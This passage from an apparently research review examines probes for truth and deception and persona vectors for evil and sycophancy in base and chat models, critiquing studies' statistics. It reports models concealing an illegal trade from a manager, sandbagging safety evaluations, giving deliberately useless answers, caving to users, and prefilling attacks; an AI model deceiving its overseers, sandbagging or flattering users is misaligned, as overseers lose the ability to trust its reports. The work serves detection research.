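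The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that the article presents as not having happened. It would apply even when an article accurately reports that a strike did not take place, so the result may show only that denials cluster.

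They also followed a base model, Pythia-6.9B, through pretraining. Each prompt contained several factual statements. Those before the last were either all true or all false, and a probe had to distinguish the two cases.

| Training step | Final facts completed correctly (%) | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.75 |
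| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.83 |

The separation grew gradually, alongside the model's knowledge, instead of appearing suddenly as in the small networks. The measurements are noisy. The untrained network in the first row has not learned anything about truth, so its AUC should be 0.5, but it is off by 0.12. An error of that size can't explain the whole rise, but it could easily explain the small differences between later checkpoints.

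*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tests a harder distinction, between what is true and what sounds true, in base checkpoints of OLMo 3 with up to 32 billion parameters. The worked examples in each prompt were obvious, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that had learned from the examples to judge whether a claim sounds true would get the test claims wrong.

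Across checkpoints, the model switched repeatedly between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, even though its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. Wen and colleagues found the same switching on other tests of whether a model relies on shallow patterns.

They compared the probabilities of the model's answers instead of using probes, so this doesn't contradict the steady rise in Pythia. Most of the facts in the Pythia prompts probably also sounded true, so a probe could have become better at detecting plausibility while the model's ability to tell plausibility from truth came and went. Alternatively, the activations might represent truth throughout while only the answers switch, as in some of Laubrock's base models. Probing the OLMo 3 checkpoints on surprising truths would distinguish between these explanations.

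The switching may matter for alignment. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints, one that did consistently well across their tests and one that did badly, and gave both the same post-training. They then tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer to get it to continue. The first model scored 53% for robustness and the second 21%. This is a rare case of a measurement on base models predicting how well later safety training holds up. However, the result comes from very few checkpoints in one pretraining run, and the tests covered much more than truth.

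### False statements and deceptive ones

A probe that detected falsehood perfectly would still make mistakes about deception. Suppose a story ends with Anna telling Ben, "The bridge is closed." The same words can be any of the following:

| What the story has established | False? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna knows the bridge is open and wants Ben to miss his train | Yes | Yes |
| Anna has seen an old sign and is trying to help | Yes | No |
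| Anna knows the bridge is closed and is trying to help | No | No |
| Anna thinks the bridge is open and wants Ben to miss his train, but it has just closed | No | Yes |

A truth probe should group the first case with the second, and a deception probe should group it with the last. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude deception from what they mean by truth. They also exclude obedience, as when a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt.

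People and language models can also deceive by saying something true but misleading. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceived without saying anything false.

Bürger and colleagues found that a truth probe can misclassify such cases. They gave the chat version of Llama 3 8B role-playing scenarios, such as one about an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites. Their probe, trained only on simple factual sentences, correctly classified 94% of the clear lies and clearly truthful replies, but only 59% of the ambiguous lies. In one ambiguous lie, the agent admits to a minor termite problem about a year ago. The 59% figure is rough because there were only 18 ambiguous lies.

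The 94% may also overstate how well the probe detects lying, because the model mostly lied when it had an incentive to and mostly told the truth otherwise. A probe that detected only the incentive would also have scored well. The best check is the honest replies the model gave despite an incentive. The probe classified 82% of these correctly, but there were only six.

It is also unclear whose intent a probe would detect in a base model, because the model continues text by many authors, with both honest and dishonest characters. Representing a character's deceit should help the model predict text, since a swindler's next line is easier to predict if you keep track of what he is hiding. Ravfogel and colleagues' results suggest a simple version of this. In Llama 3 8B, the right answer to a question was less than a quarter as likely after two false statements as after two true ones. Adding the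 truth direction made the right answer more likely again.

A probe on a base model could show at most that the model represents a character as lying. The model hasn't yet been trained to speak for itself, so the probe couldn't show that the model is trying to mislead its reader. The probe would be useful for alignment if post-training led the model to use the same representation when the assistant itself deceives. Researchers have begun to ask whether representations of character traits carry over in this way.

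### Honest and dishonest instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive instead of the falsehood. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how they built the training data. Each fact appears twice, once after each of these instructions:

- "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world."
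- "Pretend you are a deceptive person making statements about the world."

The researchers insert the same statement after each instruction, such as one about the size of the blue whale, instead of having the model write it. They record the activations at the statement's tokens but leave out the last five, so that the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the..." but not the word that makes the statement true or false. They then train a logistic regression to tell which instruction preceded the statement.

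The answers in this design are identical, so a probe can't rely on giveaway wording in them. But the instructions still affect the activations at later tokens, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the prompt contained the word "deceptive". The important test is therefore whether the probe works when nobody has told the model to deceive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe detected deceptive responses on at least some tests. Natarajan and colleagues report AUCs above 0.96 on several sets of model responses. In one, a model acting as a stock trader makes an illegal trade on inside information and conceals this from its manager. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) also reports that probes of this type detected when chat models had deliberately given useless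 answers to dangerous requests.

The probe also flagged some completely honest responses. In later work that Natarajan and colleagues cite, such probes often flagged fiction and role-play. This might be because the training instructions ask the model to *pretend*, or because the probes partly distinguish reciting facts from writing anything else.

### How much depends on the instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, varying four design choices. They calculated how much of the variation in AUC each choice explained, and did the same with the chat model Llama 3.3 70B.

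| Choice | Variance explained, Gemma 2 9B (%) | Variance explained, Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Training facts | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Which tokens to use | 0.6 | 0.3 |

They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent and not the content of the statements. The small effect of the training facts supports the claim about content, but the large effect of the instructions is just as compatible with probes that detect features of the instructions themselves. These percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. Instructions about white lies, forgery and concealment differ from each other far more than one list of short facts differs from another.

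On Gemma, the original pair of instructions gave AUCs that ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets, with an average of 0.689. The AUC on sandbagging was 0.518, barely above chance. This variation suggests that there is no single representation of deceptive intent, since most sensible instructions should be able to find one if it existed.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 specific types of deception. The best probe for each dataset averaged 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the single probe that did best on a separate validation set. The 0.797 figure is too optimistic, because they chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data that they scored it on. But some of the advantage is real, because when they split a dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

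The score of 0.374 came from one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and must tell a customer whether the company knew about faulty software. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it flags honesty as suspicious when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified this case correctly.

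### Changes of style, and four hypotheses

Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined why these probes fail, using four Gemma 3 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, each model answered factual questions after being told to be honest or to give false answers. The models wrote these answers themselves, unlike in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' data. Probes on the last token had AUCs of at least 0.998 at every model size, while a word-based classifier was close to chance.

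That result is less impressive than it looks, because the word-based classifier can't have seen the instructions, which would have given the labels away, while the probes could have picked them up through the activations. There is good evidence that they did. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly, and in the two models Kumar checked, the probes flagged these correct answers as reliably as the lies. The probes were detecting the instruction to lie, whether or not the model had followed it.

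Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, a robot or a poet. The average AUC fell to 0.65 in the smallest model, 0.76 in the next, 0.61 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.49 in the largest. Kumar attributes the drop in the largest model to overly narrow training data, because adding four of the styles to that data raised the AUC on the other four to 0.98.

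The detailed results suggest a different main cause. The second experiment on the largest model used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and the original probe already did much better there:

| Style not used in training | Original probe, layer 27 | Original probe, layer 34 | Probe trained on four other styles, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
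| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer, and the extra styles added about six points. Kumar had chosen layer 27 because the probe scored nearly 1 there on the original data. A near-perfect score on easy data is a poor guide to which layer will work on harder data.

Kumar also tested whether the models encode deception as a single direction, a subspace of several dimensions, a cone (in which a direction represents deception but its opposite doesn't represent honesty), or a by-product of uncertainty about the next token. The evidence against the uncertainty hypothesis is strong. Probe scores correlated only weakly to moderately with uncertainty, and removing the part of the scores that uncertainty could predict lowered the AUC by at most 0.004. The test for the cone was inconclusive.

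A linear probe on the full activations uses a single direction, and in Kumar's tests it had an AUC of 0.998 or more. Kumar still rejects the single direction, partly because a probe limited to the direction of greatest variation had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five such directions together gave more than 0.90. This comparison shows only that the useful direction isn't the one along which activations vary most, which was also true of the harm direction in Llorente-Saguer's models.

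Transfer between types of deception is much better evidence. Kumar used two other datasets, one of characters who deceive in role-play and one of MASK answers that contradict the model's beliefs. These are the AUCs for the largest model:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
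| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each type is almost perfectly separable on its own, but probes trained on one type rarely work on another. Retraining them at the layer that suited the new dataset didn't help on average. Natarajan and colleagues found the same pattern on a different Gemma model, where probes trained directly on each of ten datasets had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them.

With an AUC of 0.15, the probe ranks most pairs in the wrong order, so it has found a feature that correlates with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other, much as the affirmative truth direction reverses on negated sentences. Probes often reversed on MASK, but not always. Kumar's probes trained on instructed lies scored below chance there in three of the four models, but 0.75 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Natarajan and colleagues' original probe scored 0.37 on one part of MASK and 0.84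 on another. If such probes detect pressure to behave in a certain way, or departures from an assigned role, some MASK scenarios could easily reverse their scores. Bürger and colleagues fixed the negation problem by adding negated sentences to the training data. Training on several types of deception together might similarly isolate what they share, if they share anything.

### What nobody has tried on a base model

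None of these deception probes came from a base model. Kumar chose chat models because they comply with instructions to deceive, which base models do less reliably. So although there is good evidence that base models linearly separate true from false statements, there is almost none about whether they do the same for deceptive and sincere ones.

A first attempt would take little work. The standard training data include instructions for a chat model to pretend to be a deceptive person, so they already contrast two characters. Researchers could rewrite the instructions as narration ("A deceptive person said that...") and give the same statements to the released Gemma 3 base models. A probe would probably separate the two sets easily, but it might only be detecting the word "deceptive".

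Stories like the one about Anna would make a better test. Researchers could write several hundred, each in four versions with the same final sentence, and record the base model's activation at the end of that sentence. The probe would have to group the versions by Anna's intention, regardless of whether the bridge was closed. A text-only baseline would need the whole story as input, since words like "secretly" could reveal the intention. The test stories should also describe kinds of deception missing from the training stories. If the probe passed, the next step would be to apply it unchanged to the chat model's own answers on MASK, where prompts pressure the model to lie without explicitly instructing it to deceive.

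Even that would cover only one pretraining corpus. To find out whether more examples of deception give a clearer direction, someone would have to pretrain several models on different amounts of text in which the reader can tell that a speaker is lying, such as detective fiction or court reports. All the models would then need the same honesty training. Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments with small networks come closest, but the false statements they used were random errors, not lies told by a speaker who knew the truth.

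## Malicious and sycophantic characters traced through pretraining

Base models can write as many characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training elicits and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, instead of building a new one, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is right, a direction for malice or flattery in a base model should still affect the chat model made from it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* by following such directions from the first days of pretraining to the finished chat model.

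### Persona vectors in a base model

A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on text that shows a trait and on text that shows its opposite, both written by the model. Chen and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for chat models, which they instructed to show the trait or its opposite.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character in the third person because base models don't reliably follow instructions. One description begins "Alex operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm." The opposite description gives Alex a strong ethical compass. They followed each description with an unfinished situation, such as Alex finding his neighbor's lost wallet, and the model continued the text. For each trait, they combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 situations. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended character and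 for coherence, and they kept only those that scored above 50 on both.

To steer, they added the persona vector v to the activation h at one layer while the model wrote:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction. The factor μ is the average length of the steered model's activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. Activations change greatly in size during pretraining, so without μ the same added vector could be huge relative to the activations at one checkpoint and negligible at another. With c = 0.5, a common setting in the study, the added vector is half as long as the average activation. Adding it to an activation of average length turns that activation by about 27 degrees if the two are perpendicular.

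They did this at 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Using 20 new situations with no information about Alex's character, they measured the effect as the average trait score with steering minus the average without it.

### Usable vectors after 0.2% of pretraining

The first vectors appeared at 12.6 billion tokens, which the paper gives as 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model could not write enough coherent text in character. The method therefore can't detect a direction that exists before the model is fluent, so the directions may have formed earlier.

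The table shows how much each checkpoint's own vector raised the trait score, in points out of 100.

| Pretraining tokens | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | no vector |
| 41.9 billion | 11.5 | 20.9 | 22.5 | −1.0 |
| 415 billion | 15.6 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 4.7 |
| 2.97 trillion | 17.6 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
| 6.03 trillion | 10.7 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 5.7 |
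| 6.08 trillion (final) | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

The sycophancy effect fell from 36 to 16 points over the last 1% of pretraining. Swings that large suggest the measurements are very noisy, so the table is good evidence that the directions exist early but doesn't reliably show how they grow.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues think that traits appear in order of how common and how simple they are in the training text, with humor last because it requires more skill. This would fit the idea that a model needs enough examples of a concept, but they didn't count examples, and three of the four traits appeared at the same checkpoint. Humor was also easier to steer in Apertus-8B, the second model they studied, although Apertus was rarely funny when prompted to be.

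They ran two controls at five of the checkpoints, one replacing the persona vector with a random direction of the same length and the other randomly swapping the texts' labels before subtracting the means. Neither control moved the scores much, and the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large. The controls show that neither strong steering in a random direction nor an arbitrary contrast within the same texts is enough to produce text that the judge rates as evil.

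Like shuffled labels for probes, these controls can't show whether the vector represents malice or something that accompanies it, such as violent vocabulary. Steering with the impolite vector and scoring the output for evil would be a more specific test. The evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel over pretraining, so the two traits may overlap.

### Steering the finished chat model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied the base vectors to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the finished chat model. They conclude that vectors from early pretraining still steer it. The size of the effects makes this much less impressive:

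| Trait | Vector from 12.6 billion tokens | From 210 billion | From the final base model | From the chat model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.09 | 5.15 | 11.30 | 19.36 |
| Sycophantic | 4.71 | 9.02 | 7.11 | 20.14 |
| Impolite | 0.79 | −0.10 | 9.61 | 20.60 |
| Humorous | no vector | 0.18 | 1.15 | 8.59 |

The earliest evil vector raised the score by less than a tenth of a point. This effect is statistically significant, presumably because the unsteered chat model almost always scores near zero, but it is too small to matter in practice. Impolite vectors had no significant effect until about halfway through pretraining. Sycophancy is the only trait that supports the claim from the start, and its support is modest.

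The results on Apertus-8B are similarly mixed. Vectors from the final base model raised sycophancy in its chat model by 30 points and impoliteness by 29, but evil by only 5. The sycophancy vector from the first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), had no significant effect on the chat model.

### Why a vector with a cosine of 0.3 can still steer

The earliest OLMo vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final base model's vectors. That is a strong resemblance by Galeone and colleagues' rule that unrelated directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for OLMo's 4,096 dimensions. But activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others. If nearly all the variation were in 60 dimensions, the typical cosine would be about 0.13, much closer to 0.3.

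A push along the earliest vector moves the activations 30% as far in the final direction as an equal push along the final vector. If the effect on the chat model depended only on that movement and were proportional to it, the earliest vectors would have 30% of the final vectors' effect, or 3.4 points for evil and 2.1 for sycophancy. The actual effects are 0.09 and 4.7 points. For evil, the chat model may barely respond until the push passes some threshold.

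The early sycophancy vector may do better than predicted because the final vector is itself an imperfect estimate of a direction that produces the trait. Suppose that both vectors, scaled to length 1, have the same component s along that direction, and that their remaining parts are orthogonal to each other. Their cosine is then s². A cosine of 0.3 gives s ≈ 0.55, so the early vector could contain as much of the effective direction as the final one.

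Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison of three ways to elicit evil fits this explanation. Besides descriptions of Alex, they used dialogues and short stories. The three resulting vectors had cosines below 0.5 with each other, but each raised evil scores in the final base model, by 10 to 13 points on average. Pooling the three kinds of text should have given a purer version of any shared direction, but the pooled vector did no better. This may be because descriptions produced usable text far more often than the other two, and so probably dominated the pooled text.

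Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer another explanation. To a first approximation, adding v to the activations changes the model's output scores by Jv, where the matrix J measures how sensitive the scores are to each activation. If J maps some vector n to zero, then v and v + n have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (1, 3) steer equally well, though their cosine is 0.32. Scaling both to the same length, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues do, would leave the second with only 32% of the first's effect.

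The mathematics is sound, but the evidence that real models are insensitive to most directions is weaker. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two chat models with v, then added a perpendicular vector of the same length and measured how much the output scores changed. They compared this with the change from replacing v with a random vector. In the Qwen model, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second. But the two steering vectors differ by one unit in the first comparison and by about √2 units in the second, so a model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71. The Llama model's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are all below this and are somewhat better evidence.

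Under all these explanations, successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction for a trait. A vector extracted early in pretraining can steer a later model even if that model uses a different direction for the trait.

### Does post-training only adjust the volume?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume," with most of the suppression at the preference-optimization stage (DPO). They steered the model after each stage, both with a vector extracted at that stage and with the final base vector:

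| Trait and vector | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, own vector | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Evil, base vector | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic, own vector | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophantic, base vector | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

The evil effect falls mainly at DPO, whichever vector is used. But with each model's own vector, the effect peaks after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO only brings it back to about the base model's level. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the peak arises because persona vectors are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, since the unchanged vector from the base model also had a larger effect after fine-tuning.

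For sycophancy, the training stage at which a vector's effect falls most depends on the vector. The base vector's effect fell most before DPO. Fine-tuning might have caused this drop, but so might the change of format, since the experimenters tested the base model on stories about Alex and the later models on chat prompts.

These figures all measure how far a fixed amount of steering shifts the model, not how often it is malicious or sycophantic without steering. A fall at DPO therefore means that the model has become harder to steer.

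At the same strength, the base vector had 58% of the effect of the chat model's own vector for evil and 35% for sycophancy. If post-training changed only how strongly the model expresses these traits, the two vectors would point the same way and work equally well. Part of the gap may come from extracting one vector from third-person stories and the other from an assistant's replies. Still, the results fit Marks and colleagues' word "refines" better than they fit a change in strength of expression alone.

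The impolite vectors show that a weak steering effect can be misleading. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's own impolite vector raised the score by only 2.5 points, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to the polite examples in the training data. But the final base vector, applied at a later layer and with more strength, raised it by 20 points in the same model. The fine-tuned model could still be made rude, so the weak effect probably came from the extraction or the steering settings.

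*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that chat models inherit much of their character from pretraining. Lu and colleagues had chat models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions along which the roles differed were nearly the same in the base and chat models. However, the base model was given text written by the chat model, so this result shows that it distinguishes the characters but not that it would portray them in the same way.

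Steering two base models along the direction from the average role to the chat model's default behavior made them describe themselves as therapists and consultants, and as friendly and helpful. The direction's association with being an AI seems to come later, in post-training. This supports the view that post-training starts from existing human characters and adds to them.

### What the judge counts as a trait

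The descriptions of Alex and the judge's instructions define each trait. They define "sycophantic" as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true. This differs from giving up a correct answer under pressure, because most of the situations have no correct answer.

Some of the highly rated text doesn't fit the definition of sycophancy. In one example from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens, a manager asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. In the steered continuation, Alex's clients are happy and love him, and the office is buzzing with excitement. The continuation scored 79 for sycophancy, although Alex never flatters the manager. The vector may have produced mostly a cheerful tone at that checkpoint.

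Two human raters agreed with the judge in 91% of comparisons, but the researchers chose pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Repeating the extraction with a different judge gave almost the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93, so the method is not sensitive to the choice of judge. However, both judges used the same definitions.

The content of a trait also changed during pretraining. In both OLMo and Apertus, cruelty for its own sake became more common in the texts used to extract the evil vector. Harm as a means to an end was the most common kind of evil in the text OLMo generated under steering, but the proportions of each kind depended on whether the vector came from descriptions, dialogues or stories.

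### From steering to detection

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents persona vectors as a tool for both monitoring and controlling traits. But a vector that makes a model write malicious text may not separate malicious text from harmless text on the same subject.

The best direction for detecting a trait can differ from the best direction for steering it, even in a simple case. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, and the standard deviation within each class is 1 on the first and 3 on the second. The difference in means is (1, 1). The best probe divides each coordinate by its variance, which gives (1, 0.11). It has an AUC of 0.77, against 0.67 for the difference in means. But if the trait depends on both coordinates, the probe's direction steers poorly because it hardly changes the second one.

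*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three chat models, comparing them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Persona vectors are differences in means, so their success at steering may overstate how well they would detect a trait.

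The rule may not hold for every behavior. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that it held for deception in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but reversed for sycophancy. A difference in means was best at detecting agreement with false claims, and a form of logistic regression was best at steering it. They suggest this is partly because only the last word or so of each reply in their data shows whether the reply is sycophantic.

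They also found that steering can change a model's judgment with little effect on its behavior. In role-play scenarios, the strongest steering along the deception direction moved the model's answer to "was the assistant deceptive?" by 35% of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The deceptiveness of the model's own replies changed by at most 1.3 points on a 10-point scale.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested whether probes detect new kinds of deception better when restricted to the directions that distinguish characters. They used Llama 3.2-3B, with a partial replication on Llama 3-8B. These were almost certainly chat models, because they had to follow instructions to play a role and also answer as a default assistant.

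For deception, they had the model answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the directions along which the characters differed most. The first direction separated the two groups cleanly, and the default assistant was near the honest group. They did the same for sycophancy with characters such as a flatterer and a skeptic.

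They then described each example in ten other datasets by its position along the first three directions and trained probes on those three numbers. Using only three numbers usually prevents a probe from fitting the quirks of a dataset, which an ordinary probe on all 3,072 coordinates could easily do because the largest training set had only 599 examples.

The restricted probes did better than ordinary ones on most pairs where the training and test datasets differed, and gained most where the ordinary probes had transferred badly. They sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as we would expect if ordinary probes benefit from quirks of that dataset. Directions built from deceptive and sycophantic characters together also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

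These gains are promising but uncertain. The sycophancy test sets contain only 22 to 40 examples each. With 40 examples, an AUC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, so many of the individual improvements could be due to chance. The paper describes probes on three directions but labels its main deception results as using only the first, so the number of directions may not have been fixed in advance. The results on the larger model are also a weak replication because, according to an appendix, its character directions came from text written by the smaller model.

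Moskvoretskii and colleagues' method already produces an evil vector for each OLMo checkpoint. Researchers could use these vectors, unchanged, to score stories in which the same act is malicious in one version and well-meant in another. Nobody has tried this on a base model. They would need to compare the results with a text-only baseline and the impolite vector. If the AUC rose during pretraining, they could then check whether it predicted how well the vector detects malice in the chat model.

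## Sycophancy: studies that disagree about whether it comes from pretraining

The sycophancy vector that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted early in pretraining concerns telling people what they want to hear. Most research on sycophancy measures a narrower tendency to give up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Several groups tested base models for this tendency in 2026. Some found that base models almost never do it, while others found that they do it more often than the chat models made from them.

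### Predicting the chat model's lapses from the base model

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared the base and chat versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong option. There were seven kinds of cue:

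- a user who suggests the wrong answer ("I've grown to believe that C is the answer")
- an irrelevant but true fact that points to the wrong option
- an irrelevant argument for the wrong option
- an invented earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen the wrong option
- worked examples with wrong answers
- two kinds of worked examples with a misleading pattern

They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. They counted the model as giving in if it switched to the cued option, and as holding firm if it kept the right answer.

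In the chat models, a difference-in-means direction separated the two outcomes fairly well. On datasets not used to compute the direction, its average AUC was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Subtracting the direction during inference restored the right answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where a cue had changed it, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

Four of the five base models almost never gave in, which left too few examples to build a direction from. Gupta and colleagues therefore borrowed the labels from the chat models:

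1. They ran the chat model on each prompt and noted whether it gave in or held firm.
2. They gave the same prompts to the base model and recorded its activations at the last token.
3. They built a direction from the base model's activations, using the chat model's labels, and measured its AUC on a dataset they had left out.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 with the cues removed from the prompts.

The last step controls for question difficulty. A chat model may give in mostly on hard questions, and the base model's activations could encode difficulty without representing the cue. Only the difference between the two AUCs depends on the cue.

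That difference was between +0.01 and +0.09 in the four base models that rarely gave in, and for Mistral it was indistinguishable from zero. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, it was −0.03, which was not significant either. The averages over the other four families differ a lot by type of cue:

| Cue | Chat model, AUC | Base model with cue, AUC | Base model without cue, AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
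| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| Irrelevant argument | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 | +0.05 |
| Misleading pattern in examples | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| Wrong answers in examples | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| Invented earlier answer | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

The cosine similarity between the base and chat models' directions was also only 0.04 to 0.10, except in Qwen, where it was 0.19. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes the susceptibility and makes its linear signal three to five times as strong.

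The comparison behind "three to five times" is uneven because it uses the chat models' signal above chance but the base models' signal above the difficulty control. When both are measured from chance, the signal for a user's suggestion is 0.33 in the chat models and 0.20 in the base models, a ratio of less than two. For the other cues, the base models are close to chance by either measure.

The borrowed labels also limit what the test can show. It measures whether the base model's activations predict which questions its chat model will give in on, which is a demanding standard for a base model. Every cued prompt contains a cue, whether or not the chat model gave in, so a base model could represent the user's opinion perfectly and still score 0.5.

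### Prompts that most base models can't answer

The claim that base models almost never give in rests on a large difference in counts. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave in 11 times and the chat version 5,953 times. But the base model also had far fewer chances to give in, because it got many fewer questions right to begin with. It either gave in or held firm in 3,173 cases, compared with 12,686 for the chat model.

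Gupta and colleagues made the base model's prompts identical to the chat model's, byte for byte, which implies that they used the chat template. A base model may not answer such a prompt at all. If it outputs "A" regardless of the question, it counts as correct whenever the answer is A. No cue changes its output, so it looks perfectly resistant to sycophancy.

Their counts suggest that something like this happened. On the small dataset for the seventh cue, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 each resisted the cue on exactly 81 questions and followed it on none. The simplest explanation is that all four answered every question with the same letter.

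Three months later, three of the same researchers tested the effect of format directly in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). They gave base and chat models the same questions in the chat format and as plain text ending with a marker for the answer. Without cues, four of six base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in the chat format. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave in to the cue. Its first column comes from the earlier study, and the others count only questions that both the base and the chat model got right without the cue.

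| Model | Base, earlier study | Base, chat format | Base, plain text | Chat model, chat format | Chat model, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 0 | 75 | 48 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6 | 2 | 71 | 37 | 25 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6 | 19 | 33 | 77 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 46 | 51 | 15 | 19 |

The earlier counts resemble the chat-format results and differ sharply from the plain-text results for Llama and Gemma. In plain text, both base models gave in more often than their chat versions, so their low counts are almost certainly due to the format. For OLMo-2, format explains only part of the difference. Its chat version gave in more often even in plain text, although the increase was not significant when scored on the generated answers instead of the letters' probabilities. Mistral was not part of this comparison.

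Format also explains why Qwen looked like an exception. Its base model can answer in the chat format, and it gives in about as often there as in plain text, where its rate is similar to those of the other three. Gupta and colleagues had suggested that chat-model text in Qwen's pretraining data might partly explain the exception. That text may well be why the base model can handle the chat format, but it didn't necessarily make the model more sycophantic.

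### Attention heads that exist before post-training

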